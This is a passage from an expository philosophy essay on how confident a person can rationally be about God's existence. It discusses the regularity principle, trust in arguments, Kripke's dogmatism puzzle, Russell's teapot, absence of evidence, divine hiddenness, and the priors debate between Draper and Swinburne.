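Another argument is about bets. If Ben's credence in a claim is 0, he should think it fair to give away a ticket that commits him to paying its holder a dollar if the claim is true. He gains nothing if the claim is false and loses a dollar if it is true, which looks like a bad deal unless he has truly ruled the claim out.

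The simplest argument is that a possible claim is more likely than a contradiction, which has probability 0, so a possible claim must have a probability above 0. Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, mentions the related idea that credence should reflect the strength of the evidence. On that view, a credence of 1 requires indisputable evidence, which we never have for a claim that might be false.

### Objections from infinity and from decision theory

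Easwaran thinks that none of these arguments succeeds. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board, and a vertical line runs exactly down the middle. If a strip around the line is a tenth as wide as the board, the dart has a one in ten chance of landing in it. If the strip is a millionth as wide, the chance is one in a million. The line lies inside every such strip, so the probability of hitting it is smaller than any ordinary positive number, yet the dart could land there. An endless series of coin tosses that all come up heads raises the same problem.

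Some defenders of regularity reply that these probabilities are infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* uses a round dartboard to show a problem with this reply. The example starts with a line from the centre to the edge, like the spoke of a wheel, and keeps adding spokes without end, each one radian (about 57 degrees) further round than the last. No two spokes coincide, because no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Rotating the entire pattern by one radian moves each spoke to where the next one was, which leaves the old pattern without its first spoke. If every possible outcome has a positive probability, a dart is less likely to hit the rotated pattern than the original, although the two differ only by a rotation. A person who obeys regularity therefore cannot treat all directions alike,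 even if she has no reason to favour any of them.

Easwaran also replies to the arguments themselves. He rejects step 3 of the stubbornness argument because some accounts of conditional probability do not define it by division. On these accounts, the credence in a claim can rise from 0, provided that the evidence for it also had a credence of 0. Ben can turn down the bet, even if its expected value is exactly zero, because he might lose and cannot win. A possible claim can rank above a contradiction, even though both have a credence of 0, because the claim is true in some situations the person has not ruled out and the contradiction is true in none. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to this kind of ranking, so the debate about infinite cases is still open.

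Hájek argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that regularity also conflicts with Bayesian decision theory, on which people should choose the action with the highest expected value. Pascal's wager illustrates how such a conflict can arise. If heaven is infinitely good, any action with a positive chance of leading there has infinite expected value. It is barely possible that God sends people to heaven for eating toast. Someone who gives every such possibility a positive credence must assign going to church and eating toast the same infinite expected value, so the theory no longer helps her choose between them. One could also attribute the problem to heaven's infinite value and keep the credences positive.

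Tang lists more everyday exceptions. A person can apparently be certain that she exists, or that she is experiencing blackness when she is, though neither is a truth of logic. An all-knowing God would also be certain of every fact about the world, and it would be strange to call that certainty irrational.

Little of this helps someone who wants to give a disputed religious claim a credence of exactly 0. The evidence that a saint cured a blind man would be letters, medical records and testimony, all of which had some positive probability before anyone found them, unlike a dart hitting a line of no width. Even on Easwaran's account, such evidence cannot raise a credence of 0, so the charge of stubbornness still applies. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that the infinite cases philosophers discuss most do not come up in scientific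 practice, and argues that ordinary probabilities can keep "enough" regularity for the cases that do.

Even if there are infinitely many possible gods, each can have a positive probability. A person could give 1/2 to the first possibility on an endless list, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on, for a total of 1. Most will have to be very improbable, but each has to get zero only if all of them must be equally probable.

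Regularity is a weak requirement, however. Someone who gives God's existence a probability of 1 in 10^300 satisfies it, but would need a hundred independent pieces of evidence, each with a Bayes factor of 1,000, to reach even odds. In practice he is about as immovable as Ben. It is more useful to ask how close to 0 or 1 a person can justifiably go.

### If God exists necessarily

Many theists think that God exists necessarily, meaning that God could not have failed to exist. This is a claim about metaphysical possibility, which concerns how things could have been, regardless of what anyone knows. If God would have to be a necessary being, then God exists either in every possible situation or in none. It can seem to follow that the only sensible credences are 1 and 0, and that an agnostic whose credence is 50% is making a mistake.

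A preliminary draft, *On the Incoherence of Agnosticism*, argues for this conclusion roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a person gives God's existence some positive probability on her evidence.
2. Then she must accept that her evidence does not rule God out, so it is possible for that evidence to exist and for God to exist as well.
3. So it is possible that God exists.
4. If a necessary being exists in one possible situation, it exists in all of them. So God exists, and exists necessarily.
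5. Necessary truths have probability 1, so she should be certain that God exists.

Step 4 relies on S5, a system of logic in which what is possible does not vary from one possible situation to another. By the same reasoning, someone who gives a positive probability to God's non-existence should be certain that there is no God. The draft concludes that people can only be certain that God exists, be certain that God does not exist, or assign no probability at all. This result is awkward because the draft begins by calling both kinds of absolute certainty indefensible.

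The mistake is in step 2, which moves from what a person cannot rule out to what is metaphysically possible. Suppose a teacher asks a student whether 8,633 is prime. Between 8,000 and 9,000 there are 400 numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and 110 of them are prime, so before doing any division the student might sensibly put the probability that it is prime at 27.5%. But 8,633 is 89 × 97 and could not have been prime. If the argument worked, giving each answer some probability would commit her to being certain both that the number is prime and that it is not.

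The draft accepts this sort of consequence for mathematics and applies the argument to Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But 110 of the 400 numbers are prime, so a student who gave each one a 27.5% chance of being prime would be perfectly calibrated. If she felt obliged to be certain and always said "not prime", she would be wrong 110 times.

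The problem also arises outside mathematics. As Tang notes, many philosophers think it is metaphysically necessary that water is H2O, yet people had to discover this by experiment. Being certain of it before the experiments would have been irrational. Easwaran allows for this by counting as possible anything a person has not ruled out, even if it is metaphysically impossible.

An agnostic can therefore be 50% confident that a necessary God exists, but she should then also be 50% confident that such a God is possible. Some arguments for God start from the premise that God possibly exists. For a necessary being, that premise is as strong as the conclusion, even though it sounds modest. An atheist can start from the equally modest-sounding premise that there is possibly no God and reach the opposite conclusion by the same steps.

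A remaining difficulty is that standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, whether or not anyone has proved it, so it doesn't allow the student's 27.5% either. This problem isn't specific to claims about God. It is a reason to want a better theory of how people should reason before they have worked everything out.

### Internal and external confidence

People who are nearly certain about God often have an argument in mind. An argument may give its conclusion an extreme probability, but only assuming the argument is sound. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this probability internal confidence. External confidence is how confident a person should be after allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong.

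Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the formula. They were writing about unlikely catastrophes, but it applies to any claim X and any argument about it. Let A be the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it is not. Suppose an argument gives X a probability of one in 10^20, a woman is 99% confident that the argument is sound, and without it she would think X 50% likely. Her credence in X should be

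(10^−20 × 0.99) + (0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5%. Nearly all of this comes from the chance that the argument fails. If the argument had yielded one in a million instead of one in 10^20, she would still be at about 0.5%. What matters is how far she trusts it and what she would think without it.

| Trust in the argument | Final credence if 50% without it | Final credence if 10% without it |
|---|---|---|
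| 90% | 5% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 99.9999% | 0.00005% | 0.00001% |

Ord and colleagues argue that when a faulty argument gives an extremely low probability, the figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because practically any other value is higher. Alexander adds that if an argument is flawed, we should move back towards what we thought before we heard it. If a man hallucinates an angel who tells him that a candidate's chance of winning an election is 999,999,999 in a billion, nobody would accept the figure on the ground that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

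Confidence of 99% in an argument is often too high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got the scrutiny that those in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. About 1 to 2% of drug administrations in hospitals involve a dose error, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. None of these rates carries over directly to philosophy, but arguments about God are hardly easier to check than a drug dose. They also tend to have several disputed premises. If five independent premises each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%.

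One claimed disproof of God is the argument that an all-powerful and perfectly good creator would not allow any suffering. If it is sound, God does not exist, so P(X | A) is 0. A reader who trusts the argument at 90%, and would otherwise be at 50%, should give God's existence a credence of 5%, which makes her a confident atheist but not a certain one. A claimed proof works the same way. If another reader trusts an argument from the beginning of the universe to a creator at 90%, and would also be at 50% without it, his credence should be (1 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1), or 95%.

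At most one of the two arguments is sound, so confidence in the two cannot add up to more than 100%, and nobody can consistently be 90% confident in both. Similarly, a reader who is still 30% confident that God exists after studying the disproof can be at most 70% confident that it is sound. How far to trust an argument therefore depends partly on how plausible its conclusion already was. A theist who finds no flaw in a disproof may still reasonably suspect that it has one, as may an atheist who finds no flaw in a proof, though someone who does this every time will never learn anything from an argument.

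More arguments can help. Two independent arguments that each deserve 99% trust have only a 0.01% chance of both being unsound, which would bring the 0.5% down to 0.005%. But arguments on the same side of the debate about God often share assumptions about what needs a cause or what a good being would do. If one of those assumptions is false, every argument that relies on it is unsound.

In Alexander's most extreme example, someone in an online discussion of creationism calculated that the 60,000 proteins of a living cell had 1 chance in 10^4,478,296 of coming together by accident, and concluded that the odds that God made the cell were 10^4,478,296 to 1. Alexander thinks the arithmetic is probably right. The mistake was to treat the probability of one particular kind of accident as the probability that life arose without God. The calculation is based on all the proteins coming together at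 once and at random, which is not what evolutionary biologists propose.

Suppose a reader would otherwise be 50% confident that the first cell needed a creator. Even if he is 99% sure that the calculation applies to any origin of life without one, it can raise his confidence to at most 99.5%. If he is 1% sure that it applies, which is more realistic, his confidence rises only to 50.5%.

An atheist can make the same mistake. Suppose he calculates from physics that a dead body has one chance in 10^30 of coming back to life, and gives that as the probability that a reported resurrection happened. The calculation is an excellent reason to think that the man did not revive naturally, but it assumes that nothing outside physics intervened, and the believer claims that something did.

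Extreme figures can also rest on a bad argument for a true conclusion. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started running, some people feared that it might destroy the world. In the online debate that Alexander describes, one commenter put the chance at 1 in 10^25 because cosmic rays had long been causing similar collisions without harm. But physicists who had studied the risk pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might not. They needed a different argument, about white dwarf stars, to show that the collider was safe. The commenter was right that the collider would not destroy the world, but had not allowed for the gap in the cosmic ray argument when giving such extreme odds.

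### When very small probabilities are right

*Advancing Certainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can worry too much about overconfidence. A common test of confidence in a given claim is to ask whether you could make a million statements with as much authority and be wrong only once. The essay objects that this makes people imagine someone talking for months and slipping from exhaustion. It suggests imagining instead that you program your view of the world into a computer, which prints out the million probabilities. If you still expect more than one error, there should be a reason. Doubt about a model needs support, like any other belief. "Science has been wrong before" is poor support if we know what went wrong and have corrected it.

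The essay is right that we should not add a 1% chance of error to everything. If Bob holds one of a billion lottery tickets, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and Alexander agrees that doubts about the model do not change this. The draw might be crooked, but it is no more likely to be crooked in Bob's favour than in anyone else's. In the formula, P(X | not A) is as tiny as P(X | A). A reader commenting on the essay asks whether physicists should raise the tiny probability that a marble statue will wave its arm to something like 1%, because surveys find that people are overconfident. They clearly should not, because a waving statue was wildly improbable before anyone did the physics.

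So a very low final credence is justified when the claim would be very improbable even without the argument, as some highly specific religious doctrines may be. It is much harder to justify when it depends entirely on the argument. Someone who would be at 50% about a creator without a particular disproof needs to be 99.9998% confident in that disproof to get down to one in a million. The essay's advice is to find and fix past errors, which works best where people find out that they were wrong. Philosophers do find flaws in arguments about God, but they have no experiment to check whether any remain. People's poor record at extreme odds is also the kind of specific reason for doubt that the essay requires.

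### Kripke's dogmatism puzzle

Some people will reply that they do not need to weigh probabilities because they simply know that God exists, or that there is no God. In a lecture in 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that seems to let anyone who knows something ignore all evidence against it. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes the steps, which come to this:

1. A person knows that a certain claim is true.
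2. She also knows that if it is true, any evidence against it is misleading, in the sense that it leads to a false conclusion.
3. So she knows that any evidence against the claim is misleading.
4. She wants above all to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. So she should resolve now not to let any evidence against the claim influence her.

Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would turn every piece of knowledge into a dogma.

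Gilbert Harman answers that new evidence can change what a person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* explains his answer with a story about a parked car. A woman knows that her car is in the car park. Then Doug, a reliable colleague, tells her that he saw a tow truck take away a car just like it. Before he spoke, she could infer that any such report would be misleading. Now she no longer knows where her car is, so she no longer knows that his report is misleading.

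Suppose she was 95% confident that the car was there, and thought Doug had a 5% chance of making such a report if it was and a 50% chance if it was not. She was then 97.5% confident that "either Doug will not report this, or his report will be misleading", because the statement is false only if the car is gone and Doug reports it, and the probability of that is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%. When Doug does make the report, her odds that the car is there fall from 19 to 1 to 1.9 to 1, so she is now only about 66% confident that his report is misleading. Most of her earlier confidence in the statement came from expecting him not to make the report.

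If her credence had been exactly 1, his report would have left it at 1. She could have kept dismissing evidence even after the towing company called and she saw the empty parking space. Kripke's conclusion follows only for people who are certain in that strict sense, and most philosophers think we know most things without that certainty.

Kripke replied that he was talking about a resolution made in advance. Harman explains why the woman should not ignore Doug after he has spoken, but not why she shouldn't avoid him in the first place. A believer might similarly resolve never to open a book by an atheist, or an atheist never to look into a reported miracle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one answer, which builds on a proof by the statistician I. J. Good that a person who wants to make good decisions should gather evidence whenever doing so takes almost no time or effort.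 Bob Beddor (2019) adds that it is irrational to intend to do something you can foresee will be irrational, such as ignoring good evidence. This answer is weaker when gathering evidence takes a lot of time or effort. A physicist need not read every letter about perpetual motion, and Kripke himself accepted that dogmatism is sometimes a rational strategy.

*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* goes further and argues that there may be nothing wrong with being dogmatic about what you know, if all you want is to keep true beliefs and avoid false ones. That may be so, but it is hard to use as advice. A Christian who thinks she knows that Jesus was divine, a Muslim who thinks he knows that Jesus was a prophet and not divine, and an atheist who thinks she knows that he was neither could all follow it. At least two of them would be protecting a false belief while feeling that they were protecting knowledge.

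Other philosophers think the argument goes wrong earlier. Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, denies that step 3 follows. Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the exam was cancelled, she could not reasonably dismiss this. So even before anyone tells her that, she is not in a position to know that all evidence against the exam would be misleading. Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, also doubt that people can know in advance that all contrary evidence is misleading. They suspect that the fault lies in the principle behind step 3, that we know whatever we correctly deduce from what we know.

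Harman's answer also has trouble with weak evidence, because it gives a person no reason to take account of evidence too slight to destroy her knowledge. Credences do give her a reason, since even slight evidence against her belief should lower her confidence slightly. Suppose a believer is 95% confident that God exists and learns of a consideration that is twice as probable if there is no God. Her confidence should fall to about 90%. If she encounters six such considerations, all independent, and dismisses each as too weak to matter, she will still be 95% confident when she should be about 23% confident. An atheist who starts out 95% confident that there is no God, and dismisses six equally weak, independent considerations in God's favour, makes an error of the same size.

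## When firm denial is justified

People can take weak evidence seriously and still be very sure that a claim is false. Suppose someone lists a thousand household objects, such as a trellis, a seesaw and a breadbox, and asks whether each is orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars. A person who kept an open mind and gave each object a 50% chance would expect about five hundred to be in orbit there. Someone who gave each a chance of one in a million would be much better calibrated.

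Cromwell's rule says that a claim should get a probability above zero, even if only one in a million, unless it is logically impossible. In the 1950s, a sports car in orbit around the sun would have sounded as silly as a breadbox in orbit, but SpaceX put one there in 2018. Someone who had followed the rule could have thought this wildly improbable and still accepted the news.

The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests a test of whether an atheist's credence in God is merely low. He imagines that the ordinary working of the laws of nature produces the words "Made by God" on Mars, and thinks that anyone who sees no evidence for God in this should "step back and take a break". In Econlib's *Knowledge Reality and Value Book Club Part 3*, the economist Bryan Caplan replies that the words would be excellent evidence of English-speaking life on Mars and no evidence for God. That would require the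 words to be exactly as probable without God as with God, which is hard to believe, though Caplan may be right that Martians would be the better explanation.

### Russell's teapot

*Is There a God?* (Russell, 1952) argues that it is up to believers to prove religious dogmas, not up to sceptics to disprove them. Russell imagines claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but it would be nonsense to conclude that nobody may doubt it. Yet if ancient books affirmed that the teapot existed and schools taught children about it, people would think the doubters odd.

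Russell's teapot example shows that a claim does not become believable just because nobody can refute it. That does not make every such claim false, and Russell did not say it did. He wrote in the same essay that there was "no shred of evidence" for a purpose in the universe, but that he would not "assert dogmatically" that there was none. He went further in a later letter, which *Bertrand Russell Quotes* reproduces. He wrote that nobody thinks the teapot likely enough to matter in practice, and that he thought the Christian God "just as unlikely".

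Critics mostly attack this comparison. In *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism*, Sharlow replaces the teapot with an oblong rock that has two craters. Nobody has seen this rock either, but space contains so many rocks that it would be silly to be sure there isn't one. The same goes for an unknown species of small bird in the Amazon jungle. We disbelieve in the teapot because we know that teapots are made by people and, as far as we know, nobody has launched one into space. According to Sharlow, comparing God to the teapot therefore assumes that God is improbable and cannot show it.

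Secular Frontier's *Plantinga on the Alleged “Irrationality” of Atheism* (2014) examines a newspaper interview in which Alvin Plantinga argues that if the arguments for God fail, the result is agnosticism, not atheism. Nobody has good evidence that the number of stars is even, he says, but this is no reason to believe that it is odd. He thinks Russell's teapot is different because we would have heard about a launch. The blog Outshine the Sun (2014) replies that we would also expect to see or hear many things if God existed, and we do not.

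Without evidence, a person's credence should stay at its prior, which is about 50% for an even number of stars, close to 0 for the teapot and quite high for the rock. So if evidence for God is lacking, we still need to know how probable God's existence was to begin with and how much evidence we should have expected before we can judge how confident to be.

Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, points to another difference. People who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the world, but an atheist needs some other account of why the universe exists and is the way it is. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the atheist's account will be worse. An atheist can say that the universe has no explanation, and a theist usually has to say something similar about God. Russell compared the theist to a man who said that the earth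 rests on an elephant and the elephant on a tortoise, then changed the subject when asked about the tortoise.

### The presumption of atheism

In 1972 the philosopher Antony Flew argued that debates about God should start from atheism. Odoj (2014), in *Is “The Presumption of Atheism” in Fact a Neutral Procedure?*, explains that by "atheism" Flew meant only not asserting that God exists, which he called negative atheism. On Flew's view, the theist must introduce and defend a concept of God, then give sufficient reason to think that something fits it. He compared this to the presumption of innocence, under which a court treats the defendant as innocent until the prosecution makes its case, without settling the verdict in advance.

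If the theist's case fails, that shows only that we should not assert that God exists. Someone who asserts that there is no God needs reasons too, but as Odoj points out, Flew lists duties only for the theist. Flew defended his rule by saying that it is scandalous to claim knowledge about eternal life and death without adequate grounds. Donald Evans replied that this applies equally to people who claim to know that there is no God.

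Odoj suspects that Flew relied on an unstated assumption. Courts presume innocence because they think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Flew's rule would make sense if it were worse to believe in a God who does not exist than to disbelieve in one who does. Many theists would say the opposite, so they have no reason to accept the rule as neutral.

A presumption also gives little guidance on how confident to be. Suppose it is ten times as bad to convict an innocent person as to acquit a guilty one. A court that wants to minimize expected harm should then convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. It should acquit a man who is 85% likely to be guilty, but the jurors should still believe that he is probably guilty.

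Some atheists say they need no evidence because nobody can prove a negative. Michael Antony rejects this in Philosophy Now, and so does the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig in Reasonable Faith's *Excursus on Natural Theology (Part 26)*. Craig points out that we can prove there are no married bachelors. He adds that if nobody could support atheism, that would be a reason not to believe it. Secular Frontier, which defends atheism, accepts that people who believe there is no God have a burden of proof, but argues that this burden is much lighter than the theist's because theism starts out less probable than naturalism, the view that nature is all there is.

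### When absence of evidence counts

Most successful denials do not depend on a contradiction. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, describe someone who thinks she may have left her keys on a bookshelf, looks, and sees only books. They also mention Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers never found. In both cases it is reasonable to conclude that the thing is not there, because a search would probably have found it if it were.

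Suppose that a sign has probability a if a claim is true and probability b if it is false. The probability of not finding the sign is then 1 − a if the claim is true and 1 − b if it is false, so

Bayes factor for not finding the sign = (1 − a) / (1 − b)

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the factor is 0.2/0.9. Someone who starts at even odds ends at 2 to 9, so her credence falls from 50% to about 18%. If a is 0.11 and b is 0.10, the factor is 0.89/0.90, and her credence falls only to 49.7%.

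| Probability of the sign if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Credence after finding it, from 50% | Credence after not finding it, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 91% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% | 18% |
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 99.7% | 41% |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 52% | 49.7% |

If finding a sign would make a claim more probable, failing to find it must make the claim at least slightly less probable. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong as a general rule, although it is often nearly right. In the third row, finding the sign would almost prove the claim, but not finding it means little because the sign was unlikely to turn up even if the claim were true.

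In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past rely on absence of evidence even though they rarely expect to find any. Brewer thinks they are justified because relying on it helps them investigate related hypotheses. Another, simpler reason may be that weak evidence from absence adds up. In the third row, one failed search lowers a person's confidence from 50% to 41%, but five independent failed searches would lower it to about 14%.

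The same calculation can make sense of the inference "There is no good argument for God, so I am an atheist". The philosophers Eva and Hartmann note that Bayesians have no standard procedure for updating on a lack of relevant evidence. One can treat "I looked for a good argument and did not find one" as an observation, but its force depends on how hard the person looked and how likely it is that a good argument would exist if God did.

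### Divine hiddenness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what Gary Gutting calls the "no arguments argument", which runs roughly as follows:

1. If there is no good reason to believe in God, that is itself a good reason to deny that God exists.
2. There is no good reason to believe in God.
3. So there is a good reason to deny that God exists.

The first premise needs a defence, because having no reason to expect a coin to land heads is no reason to expect tails. Limiting the premise to claims that something exists does not help, since there could be intelligent life in distant galaxies without our having any sign of it. The premise works only for things we would probably have evidence of if they existed. An atheist can therefore argue that a God would probably give people convincing evidence, and that many people do not have it. Philosophers call this the argument from divine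 hiddenness.

Suppose the sign is that everyone who is open to believing in God finds convincing evidence. A woman thinks this is 80% likely if there is a loving God and 10% likely if there is not. If she starts out 50% confident that there is a loving God and learns that many sincere seekers find nothing, her confidence should fall to about 18%. A theist may think that God has good reasons to stay hidden, perhaps so that people can choose freely, and that the sign is only 11% likely if there is a loving God. Learning that many seekers find nothing should then barely change his confidence. But he must also accept that if every sincere seeker did find convincing evidence, this would barely support his belief.

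A theist can also deny that the evidence is missing, as Plantinga does when he says that people have an inborn sense of the divine. Keith Parsons, whom Secular Frontier quotes, agrees that God would very probably have given us such a sense. But Parsons argues that we have none, so God probably does not exist unless God's existence was very probable to begin with. Paul Draper adds that people instinctively believe in many kinds of invisible agents, which we would not expect if they had a sense designed to detect one God.

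The success of science raises a similar issue. Plantinga says that we no longer need the moon to explain lunacy, but that this is no reason to deny that the moon exists. Secular Frontier replies that we would have found other explanations of lunacy whether or not there was a moon, while the long success of natural explanations is more probable if nature is all there is. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a God would act in ways science could not explain.

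The problem of evil can also rest on an absence of evidence. William Rowe argued from the fact that we know of no good reason for God to permit certain suffering. Kraay (2024), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, accepts this as evidence that there is no such reason only if we would probably have known of one. A parent's reasons are often obscure to a small child, and some theists think God's would be at least as obscure to us. An atheist can answer that a loving parent would at least reassure the child.

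Hiddenness counts only against a God who would want people to know about him, not against a creator with no interest in human beings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Draper therefore distinguishes local atheism, which denies one kind of God, from global atheism, which denies every kind. Firm local atheism is much easier to justify than firm global atheism.

### Detailed claims and rival creeds

A more detailed claim has more ways to be false. In the earlier example, the doctrines of a creed were treated as independent, but the problem remains when they support one another. If a creed has ten doctrines, each 90% probable given that the earlier ones are true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The same calculation applies to an atheist who holds ten opinions about matter, minds and morality with the same confidence.

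A claim does not get this probability back when details are added to make it fit the evidence, because adding them lowers the prior by at least the same ratio, as Econlib points out in an exchange on another subject. A reader raises the puzzle in a comment on *Eneasz Brodski Makes Silly Mistakes*, by Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein. The reader imagines a version of Islam on which God was certain to reveal exactly the words of the Qur'an. The text then had a probability of 1, compared with practically zero on most other views, so the Bayes factor is enormous. But nobody who had not seen the text would have had any reason to expect those words rather than others. Similarly, a win for lottery ticket 4,182 is not strong evidence of fraud, even though it perfectly fits the claim that someone rigged the lottery for that ticket.

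The probabilities of ten creeds that contradict one another can add up to at most 100%, so they average at most 10%. An outsider who sees no reason to prefer any of them should therefore be at least 90% confident that each is false. It doesn't follow that all ten are probably false. If she gives each a credence of 9%, she is 90% confident that one of them is true. An outsider with evidence that favours one creed could give it 60% and divide the rest among the other nine.

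Suppose instead that an atheist thinks there is a 5% chance that she has misjudged religion altogether. She should divide that 5% among the ten creeds, which gives them an average of 0.5% each, or less if she could be wrong without any of the ten being true. Giving 5% to each creed would add up to 50%.

### Draper's low-priors argument

Draper, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the cost of detail in an argument against what he calls omni-theism. This is the claim that an eternal, non-physical, all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect being created the world. He compares it with source physicalism, the view that the physical world came first and produced everything mental. The argument is as follows:

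1. The total evidence does not favour omni-theism over source physicalism.
2. Before any evidence, source physicalism is many times more probable than omni-theism.
3. So source physicalism is many times more probable than omni-theism after all the evidence.
4. So omni-theism is very probably false.

The last step works because the two views cannot both be true. If source physicalism is at least 20 times as probable as omni-theism, then omni-theism has a probability of at most 1/21, just under 5%. Source physicalism could still be less likely than not. For example, it could have a probability of 40% and omni-theism 2%, with the rest going to other views.

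To support premise 2, Draper introduces source idealism, the view that the mental world came first and produced everything physical. It mirrors source physicalism and is no more detailed, so he thinks the two start out equally probable. Omni-theism is a more detailed form of source idealism, which adds that a single mind was responsible and that this mind is all-powerful, all-knowing, eternal and morally perfect. If each of these five additions had a 50% chance given the ones before it, omni-theism would start out 32 times less probable than source idealism, and therefore than source physicalism.

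On premise 1, Draper accepts that some evidence counts against physicalism, since conscious minds are more likely if God exists. But we also know that minds depend very heavily on brains, which is more likely if the physical world came first. He thinks theists often commit a "fallacy of understated evidence" by citing a general fact that supports their view and leaving out more specific facts that do not.

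A theist can dispute either premise. She may think the evidence for God is much better than Draper allows. She may also deny that the additions are independent, since a mind might have unlimited knowledge for the same reason it has unlimited power. If one such reason accounted for all five additions, the factor of 32 would shrink to 2.

Draper also offers an argument that does not depend on a low prior. It compares omni-theism with "aesthetic deism", on which the creator is just as powerful and knowledgeable but cares more about a good story than about anyone's welfare:

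1. Aesthetic deism is at least as probable as omni-theism before any evidence.
2. Apart from the facts about good and evil, the evidence does not favour omni-theism.
3. The facts about good and evil strongly favour aesthetic deism, because good stories need struggle and suffering.
4. So aesthetic deism is many times more probable, and omni-theism is very probably false.

Richard Swinburne would reject the first premise. He thinks an all-knowing being would always do what is best unless it had some bad desire, so aesthetic deism is less simple because it has to add that desire. Draper answers that knowing what is good does not guarantee wanting to do it.

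### Le Poidevin's argument for agnosticism

Robin Le Poidevin's two premises about priors and evidence, which came up earlier, belong to an argument with four steps:

1. There is no firm basis for judging either theism or atheism more probable before the evidence.
2. There is no firm basis for judging that the total evidence favours either.
3. So there is no firm basis for judging either more probable.
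4. So nobody knows that theism is true, and nobody knows that atheism is true.

Like Draper, Le Poidevin defends premise 1 by appealing to how specific theism is, but his conception of God is much vaguer. He defines theism as the claim that something is the ultimate and intentional cause of the universe and the ultimate source of love and moral knowledge. He thinks nobody can show that this claim is more or less specific than its denial. A critic may say that other things, such as simplicity, also affect a claim's prior probability. Le Poidevin can reply that people disagree about those, which leaves no firm basis for a judgment.

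Step 3 does not follow from the premises, as Draper's comparison with reductive physicalism showed earlier. Even if Le Poidevin's whole argument works, it is compatible with Draper's conclusion about omni-theism. Someone could give an all-powerful, morally perfect creator a credence of 3% and still have no idea how probable it is that some sort of God exists. Because step 4 is about knowledge, the argument also does not show that belief or disbelief is unreasonable.

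### Is God a simple hypothesis?

Swinburne thinks a hypothesis that explains a great deal can still have a relatively high prior if it is simple, so he thinks detail is the wrong thing to count when judging an explanation. He regards a God without limits as a very simple hypothesis. Swinburne (2011), in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, accepts that theism has a very low prior but holds that its rivals' priors are far lower. He points out that the priors of rival explanations need not add up to 100%, because some of the probability goes to the possibility that there is nothing to explain.

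Suppose, with invented priors, that there was a 98% chance that no universe would exist, a 1% chance of God and a 1% chance of all other explanations together. Swinburne puts the probability of the evidence if God exists at roughly 1/2. If it is 1/10 on the other explanations, multiplying by the priors gives 0.5% for God and 0.1% for the others. The existence of the universe rules out the 98%, so God's probability is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. A low prior is therefore no problem if the rivals' priors are as low or lower. Draper's premise 2 denies that they are, which is why the dispute about simplicity matters so much.

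An unlimited being may have a short description without being simple in other ways. A commenter in Astral Codex Ten notes that "a sphere" is simpler to describe than "a small sphere", but a sphere of unlimited size need not be easier to build. It is unclear which kind of simplicity makes a claim about God more probable. Adelstein answers that God is a being of unlimited goodness, which is simple if goodness is a basic feature of reality and complicated if it is a human invention.

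Bentham's Bulldog argues that because about a third of philosophers think goodness is basic, nobody should be more than 90% sure that it isn't. He concludes that a doubter's prior for theism should be low but not trivial, perhaps 1%. But a 10% chance that goodness is basic gives a 1% prior only if theism would have a 10% chance of being true if goodness were basic. An atheist may think that far too high, since goodness could be as basic as space and time without there being a person who has an unlimited amount of it.

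In a 2025 debate with the atheist Matt Dillahunty, Adelstein suggested that God's prior probability is not too low and that the evidence raises it above 50%. Huemer (2025), in *The Probability of God*, puts both the prior and the probability after the evidence lower, but gives no numbers. He lists several arguments that an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being is impossible. For example, if God already knows everything he will ever do, he may not be free to do anything else. Huemer accepts that these arguments are controversial, but even a modest chance that one of them works limits how high the prior can be.

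### Fine-tuning and the choice of prior

Life as we know it could not exist if certain features of the universe were slightly different. Plantinga's example in the interview is the force of the Big Bang, which he says could not have differed by one part in 10^60. He thinks such fine-tuning is vastly more probable if God exists.

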